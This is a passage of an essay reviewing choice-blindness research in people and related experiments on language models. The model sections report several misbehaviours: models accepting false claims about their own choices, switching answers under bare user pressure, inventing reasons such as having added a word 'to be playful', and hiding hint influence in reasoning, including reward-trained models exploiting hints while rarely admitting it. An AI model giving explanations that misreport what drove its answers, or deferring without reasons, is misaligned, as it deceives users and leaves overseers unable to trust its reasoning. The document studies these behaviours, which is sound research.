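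The experimenter held up two photographs of faces, each with a picture of the other face hidden behind it. When the participant pointed to one, he laid both face down and slid the card hidden behind her choice across the table, using his sleeve to cover the photograph she had chosen. About two seconds later, she picked up the picture of the face she had rejected and explained why she preferred it.

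Johansson and colleagues left out two participants who had seen how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them at the time, or 13%. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose than when they had two or five seconds. Making the faces less alike had no reliable effect overall. With both unlimited time and less similar faces, participants noticed no more than 27% of the swaps.

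Afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, from what participants had thought of the experiment to whether they had noticed any swaps. Those who said they had could pick out the photographs they suspected. Participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps, counting every possible detection, even when people also picked out photographs that were never swapped. Of those who noticed none, 84% had said, before learning about the trick, that they would notice if someone did this to them. Many were surprised to learn the truth, and some could hardly believe it.

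Johansson and colleagues then compared the reasons people gave for swapped and ordinary choices. Raters who didn't know which was which judged how emotional, specific and certain each statement was, and found no differences. The two sets of statements were also similar in length and amount of laughter. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but they did so in only 5% of the statements about swapped choices.

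Some of the reasons participants gave fitted only one of the two faces. A participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say she liked the woman's dark hair, which only the woman in the swapped picture had. Another might say "because she smiled" while holding a picture of a solemn woman, when the woman she had actually chosen was smiling. The first reason is clearly invented, but the second suggests that the original choice still influenced the participant's answer. Many reasons, such as "she has a nice face", could have applied to either woman.

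People sound the same when they explain an ordinary choice as when they must be inventing a reason, so we can't recognise a true explanation by how confident or detailed it is. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, on which this similarity casts doubt on ordinary explanations as well. But the similarity gives us no reason to think that people usually invent their explanations, just as a convincing forgery gives us no reason to think that most signatures are forged. To find out how many ordinary explanations are true, researchers would need to know what caused the ordinary choices, which the card trick doesn't reveal.

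### Jam, tea and moral opinions

Strangers' faces matter little to most people, so the same researchers tried other choices. *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment at a supermarket tasting stall, where shoppers compared two jams or two teas. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers before shoppers sampled their favourite again and explained their choice. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between teas that smelled of mango and of the aniseed drink Pernod, they noticed no more than half.

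*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested choice blindness for moral opinions. The researchers asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. The statements were on a clipboard, some of them printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over the back of the board, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings did not change, so someone who had strongly opposed monitoring email now seemed to support it.

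The experimenter asked participants to read out three statements, two of which had been reversed in this way, and checked their position with a question such as "So you do agree that...?" Participants noticed about 34% of the reversed statements about principles and 49% of those about current issues at the time. Including those they pointed out later, they noticed about 47% of all reversals. Many of those who missed a reversal argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

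Participants missed 31% of the reversals of their most extreme ratings, those at the very ends of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better than others at noticing reversals. Those who were politically active were better at noticing them on current issues than on principles.

People who noticed a reversal nearly always blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Hall and colleagues saw this as an advantage of their method, since everyone makes such mistakes on forms and nobody should be embarrassed to correct one. They also doubted that people who seemed genuinely surprised by the explanation had been hiding their suspicions. But someone who thinks she may have made a mistake could still decide to say nothing.

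### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, December 2025) is the most serious challenge to these findings. Earlier researchers had mostly relied on participants to speak up without encouraging them to. Grassi and colleagues gave people plenty of time to notice swaps, tested their memory afterwards, asked why they had stayed silent, and measured their pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised.

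In the first experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and guessed which in each pair had the higher rating for beauty. In 16 of the trials, they had to explain their choice, and in eight of these the computer showed them the photograph they had not chosen. They looked at it for five seconds before speaking. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

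Participants reported 185 of the 328 swaps (56.4%) at the time and identified 277 (84.5%) afterwards. They rarely identified unswapped pairs as swapped, so guessing can't explain the result. They identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had given no sign of noticing. Ten people had said nothing about any of their eight swaps, but on average they identified almost seven of them afterwards.

Nine of these ten told Grassi and colleagues that they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Most of those who had reported only some of the swaps thought that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had malfunctioned. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with obvious surprise but explained the choice anyway. Other comments suggested indifference, for example that the two photographs were similar and the decision had been 50:50.

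Of the 41 participants, 30 mentioned the changed photographs before the researchers explained the trick, when asked only whether anything about the experiment had struck them as special. This makes it less likely that they claimed to have noticed a swap only to avoid seeming foolish, which is a possible problem with the memory test because it came after the explanation.

This also affects the evidence for confabulation. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had made up reasons for the photograph in front of them. If they knew they hadn't chosen it, they were playing along rather than confabulating, though their explanations would read as fluently in a transcript as those people gave in the card trick.

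### Faces again

The second experiment is less reassuring about people. Grassi and colleagues showed 23 participants black-and-white photographs of women's faces, similar to those in the card trick. Participants reported 110 of 184 swaps (59.8%) at the time but identified only 80 (43.5%) afterwards. Of the 68 swaps they had let pass, they identified 20.

They may have noticed some of the other 48 too, because participants later identified only 53% of even the swaps they had reported aloud. If they remembered the swaps they noticed but didn't report equally well, a rough calculation that allows for some wrong guesses suggests they had probably noticed about half of the 68.

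Grassi and colleagues pool the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the unreported swaps. The memory test detected 83% of the unreported swaps with colour photographs but only 29% of those with faces. The figure for faces is more relevant to the card trick, though it is probably too low for the reason just given.

Participants' pupils were wider on average after swaps than on ordinary trials, even when participants didn't report the swap at the time. Pupil size didn't reliably distinguish reported swaps from unreported ones. In the first experiment, a rule based on pupil size alone could tell whether a single trial was swapped or ordinary only 65.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

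Wider pupils also do not show that a person knows what surprised her. An earlier team also found that pupils widened after unreported swaps, and thought this might reflect mental effort without awareness. Grassi and colleagues object that this team did not test people's memory afterwards and so probably mixed swaps that people noticed with swaps they missed. The memory test and participants' comments make this convincing for the colour photographs. In the face experiment, however, pupils widened even after swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. Participants may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, or their brains may have registered a mismatch without their being aware of it.

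The study has other limits. Both samples were small, and each person saw eight swaps in only 16 explained choices, so they had far more chances to become suspicious than people who saw three swaps in the card trick. Participants also missed so few swaps of colour photographs that Grassi and colleagues had usable pupil measurements for only 16 missed swaps, from 11 people. With so little data, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. People can also easily suspect a fault when a computer shows the wrong picture, whereas someone who sees a photograph slide across the table has better reason to believe it is the one she pointed to.

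### Whom to believe

*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how much this sort of trust matters. Participants received hints about whether the experimenter was competent, either before or during the swaps. They were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

Accepting a swapped photograph could be sensible. Suppose a woman thinks she misremembers which of two faces she chose once in 20 times, and that a competent experimenter hands over the wrong photograph once in 1,000 times. If she finds herself holding a face she doesn't remember choosing, the odds are about 50 to 1 that her memory is wrong. If the experimenter keeps dropping cards and she thinks he hands over the wrong photograph once in 10 times, the odds are about 2 to 1 that he is wrong. She should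 trust her memory only in the second case, even though it is equally good in both.

Marchant and colleagues' result fits this explanation but also a simpler one, that people notice swaps anyway and find it easier to correct someone who is obviously making mistakes. An incompetent experimenter may also make people pay closer attention. On any of these explanations, how often people report swaps depends partly on their opinion of the experimenter, so it can't be a pure measure of how well they know their own choices.

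Embarrassment alone doesn't seem to explain why people don't mention a swap. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, gave 87 pupils aged 11 to 16 a questionnaire that measures how much someone wants approval. The pupils' scores had no significant relation to whether they noticed a swap. But the questionnaire may have missed a reluctance to accuse an experimenter, which is not quite the same as a general wish for approval.

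### How the criterion changes the rate

Among the same pupils, the detection rate depended heavily on when researchers asked. Each pupil made five choices between pictures of objects such as classroom chairs, and the computer swapped one of those choices. About 10% mentioned the swap when they wrote down their reasons. After the researchers said that some participants had seen altered choices, about 56% correctly identified the swap.

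The gap also appears in research on eyewitnesses. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, describe an experiment in which people watched films of staged crimes and picked the people they had seen out of line-ups. Two days later, the researchers presented someone else as their choice. The witnesses noticed 32% of these swaps at once and another 29% only when questioned at the end. In their own experiment, Sagana and colleagues warned some of their 119 participants in advance that mistakes can happen in such procedures. The warned participants noticed swaps sooner but didn't notice more of them in total by the end. A researcher who counted only immediate reports would have thought that the warning improved detection.

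| Choices that researchers swapped | Noticed at once | Noticed at once or identified later |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, by card trick (Johansson and colleagues) | 13% | At most 26% |
| Classroom chairs (Sauerland and colleagues) | 10% | At least 56% |
| People in line-ups (described by Sagana and colleagues) | 32% | 61% |
| Moral opinions (Hall and colleagues) | 41% | 47% |
| Colour photographs (Grassi and colleagues) | 56% | 92% |
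| Faces on a screen (Grassi and colleagues) | 60% | 72% |

People missed between 8% and 90% of the swaps, depending on the experiment and the column. The rates also depend on how many swaps each person sees. In the experiment with colour photographs, 10 of the 41 participants (24%) reported the first swap, but people became more likely to speak up as the swaps continued. To account for this, Johansson and colleagues also calculated their rates without the trials after a person's first detection. In one of their earlier computer experiments, this reduced the detection rate from 32% to 20%.

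The detection rate also depends on whether you count people or swaps. Participants in the park caught nearly half of the reversed opinions, but 69% of the participants accepted at least one of the two reversals they were shown. Both figures are correct, but citing only the second makes people seem less observant.

Neither column of the table directly measures whether people knew what they had chosen when they explained it. The first leaves out people who noticed the swap but said nothing. The second leaves out people who noticed but forgot, and it may include people who noticed nothing at the time. For example, someone who learns of the swap later can look at the two chairs, remember that she preferred the red one, and work out that the computer must have shown her the wrong one. This shows that she remembers her choice, but not that she was thinking of it when she praised the blue chair.

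How often people miss a swap also depends on what researchers change. Sagana and colleagues report that witnesses missed 71% to 82% of swaps when they had picked one face and researchers showed them another. They missed only 12% to 18% when they had said that the culprit wasn't in the line-up and researchers told them they had picked someone. Witnesses evidently kept better track of whether they had accused anyone than of whom they had accused. Grassi and colleagues mention another study, in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate missed only about 15% of the swaps.

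Johansson and colleagues made their claim about people who have no reason to suspect a swap. They had "no doubt" that most of their participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if the task had been to look for them. It is reasonable to study unsuspecting people, since people don't usually expect a trick when they make a choice, but this makes the 13% figure a poor measure of what people can do when they are paying attention.

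### Losing track of a choice or changing it

Even when someone really misses a swap, it isn't obvious what they got wrong. Suppose a woman choosing curtains picks a green fabric over a blue one, and the shop assistant brings the blue and asks why she chose it. She says it will suit the afternoon light. She may still prefer the green and be mistaken about which one she chose. Or she may now prefer the blue because she believes she chose it, in which case she is right about what she wants now. Philosophers call the first possibility choice error and the second choice change.

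The work on silent detection adds two more possibilities, because she may remember that she chose the green fabric. To tell all four apart, the assistant would have to ask her which fabric she first chose and which she prefers now.

| She says she first chose | She now prefers | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Green | She has lost track of her choice |
| Blue | Blue | Her preference has changed without her noticing |
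| Green | Blue | She has knowingly changed her mind |
| Green | Green | She noticed the swap and played along |

In most of the experiments, researchers did not ask participants both what they first chose and what they now preferred, perhaps because asking about the first choice would make participants suspicious. The evidence is limited and mixed. People tend to go on choosing a face that they wrongly believe they chose, which suggests that their preferences really do change, at least for a while. But the false belief probably comes first and produces the new preference.

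Other results suggest that people often keep their original preference after missing a swap. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) reports that when people missed a swap in their investment or pension choices, only 20% of the answers they then gave implied a significant change of preference, while 62% were consistent with what they had originally wanted.

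Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how likeable 20 faces were on a scale from 1 to 10, and then altered three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants noticed 40.5% of the alterations at the time. Later, after learning that some ratings were false, they tried to recall their original ones. Across all the altered ratings, they came within one point of the original 84.5% of the time and gave the exact false rating less than 3% of the time. They did only slightly better on alterations they had noticed, and the difference could be due to chance. Some may have reached these answers by rating the faces again instead of remembering. The false ratings still had some effect, because people's answers were further from the original for altered faces than for the others.

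People can also make the opposite mistake and reject an outcome they had wanted. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people did this very confidently if they had reached the outcome through the wrong action. This suggests that we work out what we chose partly from what we remember doing, which would help explain why convincing sleight of hand can mislead us.

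Losing track of a preference is more worrying for self-knowledge than changing it. If the woman is wrong about which curtains she chose and still prefers the green, she is giving reasons for a preference she doesn't have. If her preference has changed, she knows what she wants now, but she doesn't realise that she ever wanted anything else or that the assistant's mistake changed her mind. Whether this second case is a failure of self-knowledge depends on whether self-knowledge includes knowing how long we have had a preference and why, which is a good deal more than knowing what we prefer.

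For deliberation, the order is reversed. A woman who has lost track of her choice may have compared the two fabrics carefully and then forgotten the result. But if she now prefers the blue only because the assistant brought it, she didn't reach that preference by comparing the fabrics, even if her remark about the afternoon light was a good one. She may still have weighed them properly the first time. But changing her mind so easily suggests that she either had little reason to prefer the green or hadn't thought about it very closely, and both are understandable when the fabrics are similar.

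## How language models explain choices, including ones they did not make

Wu tried the swap procedure on people and language models, using pairs of chatbot answers from the same collection. Companies train chatbots partly on judgements from paid annotators, and sometimes from other models, about which of two answers is better. Wu wanted to know whether the annotators or models would object when someone attributed the opposite choice to them.

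### People judging chatbot answers

Fifty people recruited online each picked the better answer in 20 pairs. For ten of the pairs, they also had to write down their reasons on a page that showed only one answer, presented as their choice. Four of those pages showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant's written reasons mentioned it, which may partly explain why this result looks even worse than that of the original card trick. Nine people whose reasons never mentioned a swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also had language models sort the explanations by what they referred to, and checked the results by hand.

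| What the written reasons referred to | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| The answer the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected answer, shown on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant judged two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

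Only the 42 explanations like this one clearly defend something the person didn't choose. Wu takes the 69 that fitted the original choice as a sign that people kept some memory of it without noticing the swap. But those people may have written from memory and barely looked at the page, in which case the reasons they gave may well have been their real ones. A remark such as "Good response. I like it" isn't evidence either way. So people didn't mention 91% of the swaps, but they clearly gave reasons for the answer they hadn't chosen in about one case in five.

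Many of the choices may also have been close to toss-ups. Participants agreed with the collection's existing judgements only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Telling a model it chose the other answer

Wu then gave 200 pairs to fifteen models from eight developers. Each model picked an answer and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in between 4.1% and 33%.

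In a pilot, the model DeepSeek-V3 accepted only one of 100 false statements about its choices. In that case, it had chosen Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". Wu replied, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked for more detail. The model then wrote that Response A "stays focused, clear, and relevant", and that Response B had introduced "an unnecessary and confusing tangent".

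In another version, the model's first message gave the letter of its choice without reasons. Four of the fifteen models accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted it less often, and six almost never accepted it in either version. Wu concludes that some models catch the error only by comparing the statement with their earlier reasons, while others go back to the two answers.

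DeepSeek-R1 probably had not lost track of its choice, because the letter was still in the conversation. When Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the conversation, the two newer models he tested recovered it in all 160 trials. DeepSeek-R1 may instead have followed the user's confident statement over a single letter that it could treat as a slip. With a whole paragraph in favour of Response B in the conversation, praising Response A would have meant contradicting much more. Asking the model which answer it had chosen, before suggesting one, would help to distinguish these explanations.

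Wu also tested open pressure, using a message that did not misstate the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. A coding error spoiled this condition for two models. Among the other thirteen, the median rate of switching to the other response was 91.4%. Models that reliably corrected a false statement about what they had chosen usually abandoned that choice when the user disagreed.

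Switching answers when a user disagrees is not choice blindness, since nobody misled the models about what they had chosen. But it may be more troubling for anyone who thinks the models deliberate. A user's disagreement is some evidence that the other answer is better, and deferring makes sense when the answers are about equally good. However, the user gave no reasons, and a model that was really comparing the answers again should have kept its first choice more than occasionally.

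Wu reports that models were more likely to accept a false statement when their original preference was weak. Wu classed a preference as weak if it differed from the human judgement in the collection, which is a poor measure of how strongly the model favoured an answer. The result may show only that models are easier to talk out of choices that people disagreed with, and not that models, like people, change their minds more easily about close calls.

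All fifteen models are older than the leading ones in late 2026. The set includes GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025.

### Rereading a choice and remembering it

The annotators' 9% and the near-perfect scores of nine models were measured under different conditions, so comparing them does not show that those models know their own choices better. The annotators had to remember what they had picked while a page listed something else as their choice. The models could reread their choice, and the only evidence against it was the user's claim.

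A model that is told it made a different choice, while its actual choice is still in view, is like a person being interviewed with her own completed form in front of her. She marked B, and the interviewer says, "So you preferred A." Hardly anyone would be fooled, and if she agreed, we would suspect her of being polite. A model that accepts the false statement has therefore not failed in the same way as someone who mistakes the wrong photograph for the one she chose.

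A closer test would edit the conversation to show the model choosing A when it had chosen B, but this may be too hard for the model. The woman has a memory as well as a form, and can notice that they disagree. If experimenters edit the conversation and the model processes it afresh, no trace of the original choice remains. The best the model can do is compare the two answers again and find that it would not have chosen A. Kumaran and colleagues saw something like this when they replaced their small model's answer with an obviously wrong one. The model usually abandoned the wrong answer, but that shows only that it disagreed with it. To tell that it had never given an answer, a model would need some trace of how that answer got into the conversation.

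### Words put in a model's mouth

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had nineteen open-weight language models answer simple factual questions and tampered with their answers as they wrote. Each time a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. Cetoli tested every model on 100 questions with 101 replacements, and three language models judged the replies.

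Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent or repetitive, or got stuck on the word that didn't fit. The models said something was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, and still gave the right answer in 12% to 48%. But they said that one word had been swapped with another in fewer than 0.1% of all replies.

When a model did comment on the odd word, it tended to give an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B claimed it had added "scarf" to be playful. In a reply from Qwen2.5-72B, "Rowboat" appeared just after the answer that a week has seven days. The model apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!" A smaller Qwen model described "doormat" as a mistake in the user's question.

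Cetoli also measured surprisal, s = −ln p, where p is the probability the model had given to the token it wrote, so less expected tokens have higher surprisal. In all nineteen models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a replacement was higher than in the same model's normal answers, by between 0.06 and 0.54. At the upper end, a typical token had a probability about 42% lower than usual. Cetoli concludes that all the models register the swap internally, although hardly any can report what happened.

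This seems too strong. A stray "scarf" makes a sentence harder to continue no matter who put it there. Higher surprisal therefore shows that the text had become odd, but not that anything in the model marked the word as someone else's. The same problem arises when people's pupils widen after a swap they don't report.

Blaming typing errors doesn't count heavily against the models either, because such errors are common in the text they learn from, whereas software that replaces words in the middle of an answer is not. People who noticed that their moral opinions had been reversed on a clipboard also assumed they had made a mistake on the form. The claim to have been playful is worse, because the model can't have had that intention. Cetoli doesn't say how often models made such claims.

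The test also made detection difficult. Nobody asked the models whether anything was wrong, and the software kept replacing "the" in any comments they made about the replacements. In two studies Cetoli mentions, researchers altered a model's chain of thought, then asked about it, and found modest rates of detection. The largest model in the benchmark has 72 billion parameters, and none of the models is a leading commercial system.

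### When a model disowns a word

A study from the AI company Anthropic, which first appeared in 2025, more directly addresses what information a model can use to explain its choices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

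A model could get this right in two ways. It could work out afresh what it would have said and find that "bread" is unlikely, or it could draw on what it had already computed while reading the sentence, before the word appeared. To find out whether these earlier computations mattered, Lindsey used activation steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activations to see how its behaviour changes. He added the activation pattern for the idea of bread while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced reply.

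With the pattern in place, Claude Opus 4.1 often said that it had meant to say "bread" and invented a reason the word had come to mind. In one case the explanation was so strange that the model backed away from it, but another was plausible and the model asserted it confidently.

Lindsey ran this experiment on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with controls. Adding the pattern for a different word didn't have the same effect, so the model wasn't accepting the forced reply as its own just because its activations had been disturbed. Adding the right pattern after the forced reply, while the model read the question about it, didn't work either, so the effect depended on the activations before the word appeared. Lindsey takes this as evidence that the model checks its output against something like an earlier intention.

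That interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't fully rule out a simpler one. The added pattern may have changed how the model represented the sentence, making "bread" a more natural response when the model reassessed it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the pattern had not overwritten the words, but it may have changed their associations. He allows that the model could have worked out the answer afresh, consulted a stored intention, or done something in between.

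A random word is also easy for a model to disown, just as an unrelated photograph would be for a person who had chosen between two faces. A better comparison with choice blindness would replace the model's answer with its second choice, which it might well have given anyway.

Even so, the experiment bears on confabulation more directly than Wu's does. A model that claims to have meant "bread" is giving a false account of a word it didn't choose, but it does so because someone has tampered with the evidence it relies on. People who accept a swapped photograph are in a similar position. In both cases, the system for telling one's own choices from others' may work well enough when nobody interferes with it.

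However, Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable. In a related test, he added a pattern to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named it only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings. Newer models have since replaced them.

### Influences that explanations leave out

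In the tests described so far, the model explained a choice that someone else had attributed to it. More often, researchers let a model make its own choice but add something to the question that sways it, then check whether the model's explanation mentions that influence.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. For instance, they arranged example questions so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern, or told the models that an expert favoured a particular answer. The models shifted towards the suggested answers but gave other reasons, much like the shoppers who chose the rightmost stockings. These models had no special training in reasoning, which left open whether reasoning models would do better.

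In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model that followed a hint acknowledged it in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they exploited them more but acknowledged it less than 2% of the time.

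The basic calculation is simple. The researcher asks each question once without the hint and once with it, and keeps the cases in which the answer moves to the one the hint suggests. The disclosure rate is then

disclosure rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all changed answers).

Unlike the stockings study, this method can pick out the individual choices that the influence changed, although some answers may change by chance.

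Later studies mostly found higher rates. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. Their rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the overall rate was 69.7%. The number of parameters a model used made little difference.

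DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints at a rate of 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The 39% figure is therefore not a fixed property of the model.

### What counts as admitting an influence

Young assessed the explanations for the same 10,276 changed answers in two ways, and his figures depended heavily on which he used. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, he searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the explanations that contained none of them to a panel of three other models.

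| Hint | Disclosure according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

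In the row about the professor, nearly all the explanations mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. An explanation that reads "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then arrives at C mentions the opinion without acknowledging that it influenced the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young uses such disagreements to argue that faithfulness is not an objective property that a single percentage can capture.

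Models acknowledged hints least often when the hints were presented as their own earlier answers or as expert opinion, and most often when the hints involved breaking rules. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. All the hints in his own experiment pointed to wrong answers, so his rates may overstate how often models acknowledge hints in ordinary use, where much of the information that sways them is correct.

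Users may see less than these figures suggest. A rough word search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a final answer is often just a short summary, and leaving the hint out need not mean hiding it. Either way, a reader who sees only the final answer is less likely to learn about the hint.

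In newer models, disclosure also depends on where the information comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen open-weight models in August 2026, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, the model advised on a county vote about resettling Afghan refugees. Signs of the user's politics appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had fetched, sometimes as a plain summary and sometimes as raw emails or browsing history.

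Gema and colleagues looked at answers that matched the user's preference and counted how often the model had stated in its reasoning that it would tailor the answer. All fifteen models did this less often when signs of the preference came through a tool instead of a message, and also when they had to infer the preference. The difference between tool and message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues also measured how often models followed a preference without saying so. Asking the models to name their sources narrowed the gap between tool and message on this measure in seven models but widened it in four.

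A model's choice can match the user's preference without being influenced by it. Each scenario came with preferences on both sides, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would match about half the time. The actual match rates, pooled across models, were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model had already taken a firm position without any sign of the user's views, but some of what they counted as unadmitted tailoring may still be coincidence.

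Public evidence about leading commercial models is less detailed. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning is "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior", but reasoning can predict what a model will do next without revealing everything that influenced it.

### Influences that work through the reasoning

A model's stated reasons can affect its answer even when they leave out another influence. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to look harder for arguments for answer C. The model finds one, writes it down and answers C, but never mentions the professor. Without that argument, it would have given a different answer.

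*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) traces how the effect of a hint reaches a model's answer, and finds that even hints the model never mentions can act through the written reasoning. It also finds that models mention hints far more often when they have room to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The paper argues that a missing mention does not prove the reasoning unfaithful, but does not claim that all reasoning is faithful.

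Someone who reads a flattering review of a restaurant, forgets it, and then compares two menus with a slight bias towards that restaurant has still compared them. Her account leaves out the review, but the comparison also helped cause her choice. On the definition used here, the hint tests are evidence against deliberation only if the hint settles the answer without going through a comparison, and a disclosure rate can't show whether that happened.

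### Whether the stated reasons do any work

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether the reasons models give for choices they did make are the actual reasons. Models chose between pairs of profiles described by several graded attributes. Freedman and Toni used each model's earlier choices to estimate how much each attribute counted, and then to predict new choices. The predictions were good, so the choices depended on the attributes in a regular way. But the attribute a model said had mattered most only partly matched the one that best explained its choice.

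The models' choices responded to the considerations, which is part of what deliberation requires, but their reports about those considerations were unreliable. People who can't say whether price or noise decided a purchase are in much the same position. A regular pattern of choices is not enough for deliberation, though, since choosing by a printed scorecard would also produce one.

In September 2026, Rastogi tested the particular reasons models give for ruling out an answer (*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*). He gave small open-weight models a question with several candidate answers, each with a short profile, and asked which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. He then added the missing fact and asked the question again.

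In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to pick which of two films had the director who died later. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added that the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original answer and gave the same reason.

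Across three models and about 380 usable questions, there were 25 cases where a model switched to the rejected candidate when given the missing fact but not when given the irrelevant sentence. The reverse happened 7 times. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of comparisons Rastogi made. Three other models showed no clear difference, with counts of 10 and 6. The first three models also showed no significant effect when they chose from six candidates instead of four.

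The clearest result came from the test with six candidates, where an irrelevant sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi attached it to the rejected candidate than when he attached it to one the model hadn't mentioned, by 36 cases to 9. The rejected candidate is probably the model's second choice, so a small disturbance may be enough to change the outcome. Any single switch, including the one about the film, is therefore weak evidence that the model's reason affected its choice.

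The many cases without a switch are also hard to interpret. A model can have several grounds for rejecting a candidate, just as someone who turns down a flat because it has no lift might still refuse it after the landlord installs one if the rent is too high. *The Hole in the Wall* was not one of the two films in the question, which was a much better reason to reject it than the one the model gave. In an earlier trial, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing.

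Rastogi started a new conversation each time he asked again, so the model couldn't see its earlier answer and keep to it, the way the museum manager kept to what she had said when she asked applicants about complaints. If the model's choice changed when he supplied the missing fact, it was responding to the profiles. The test can therefore show whether a kind of consideration affects a model's choice but, as Rastogi says, not whether the stated reason caused the original choice.

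## Whether the brain decides before the person does

The best-known evidence that the brain makes a choice before the person has thought it over comes from an experiment that gave people almost nothing to think about.

### Libet's clock

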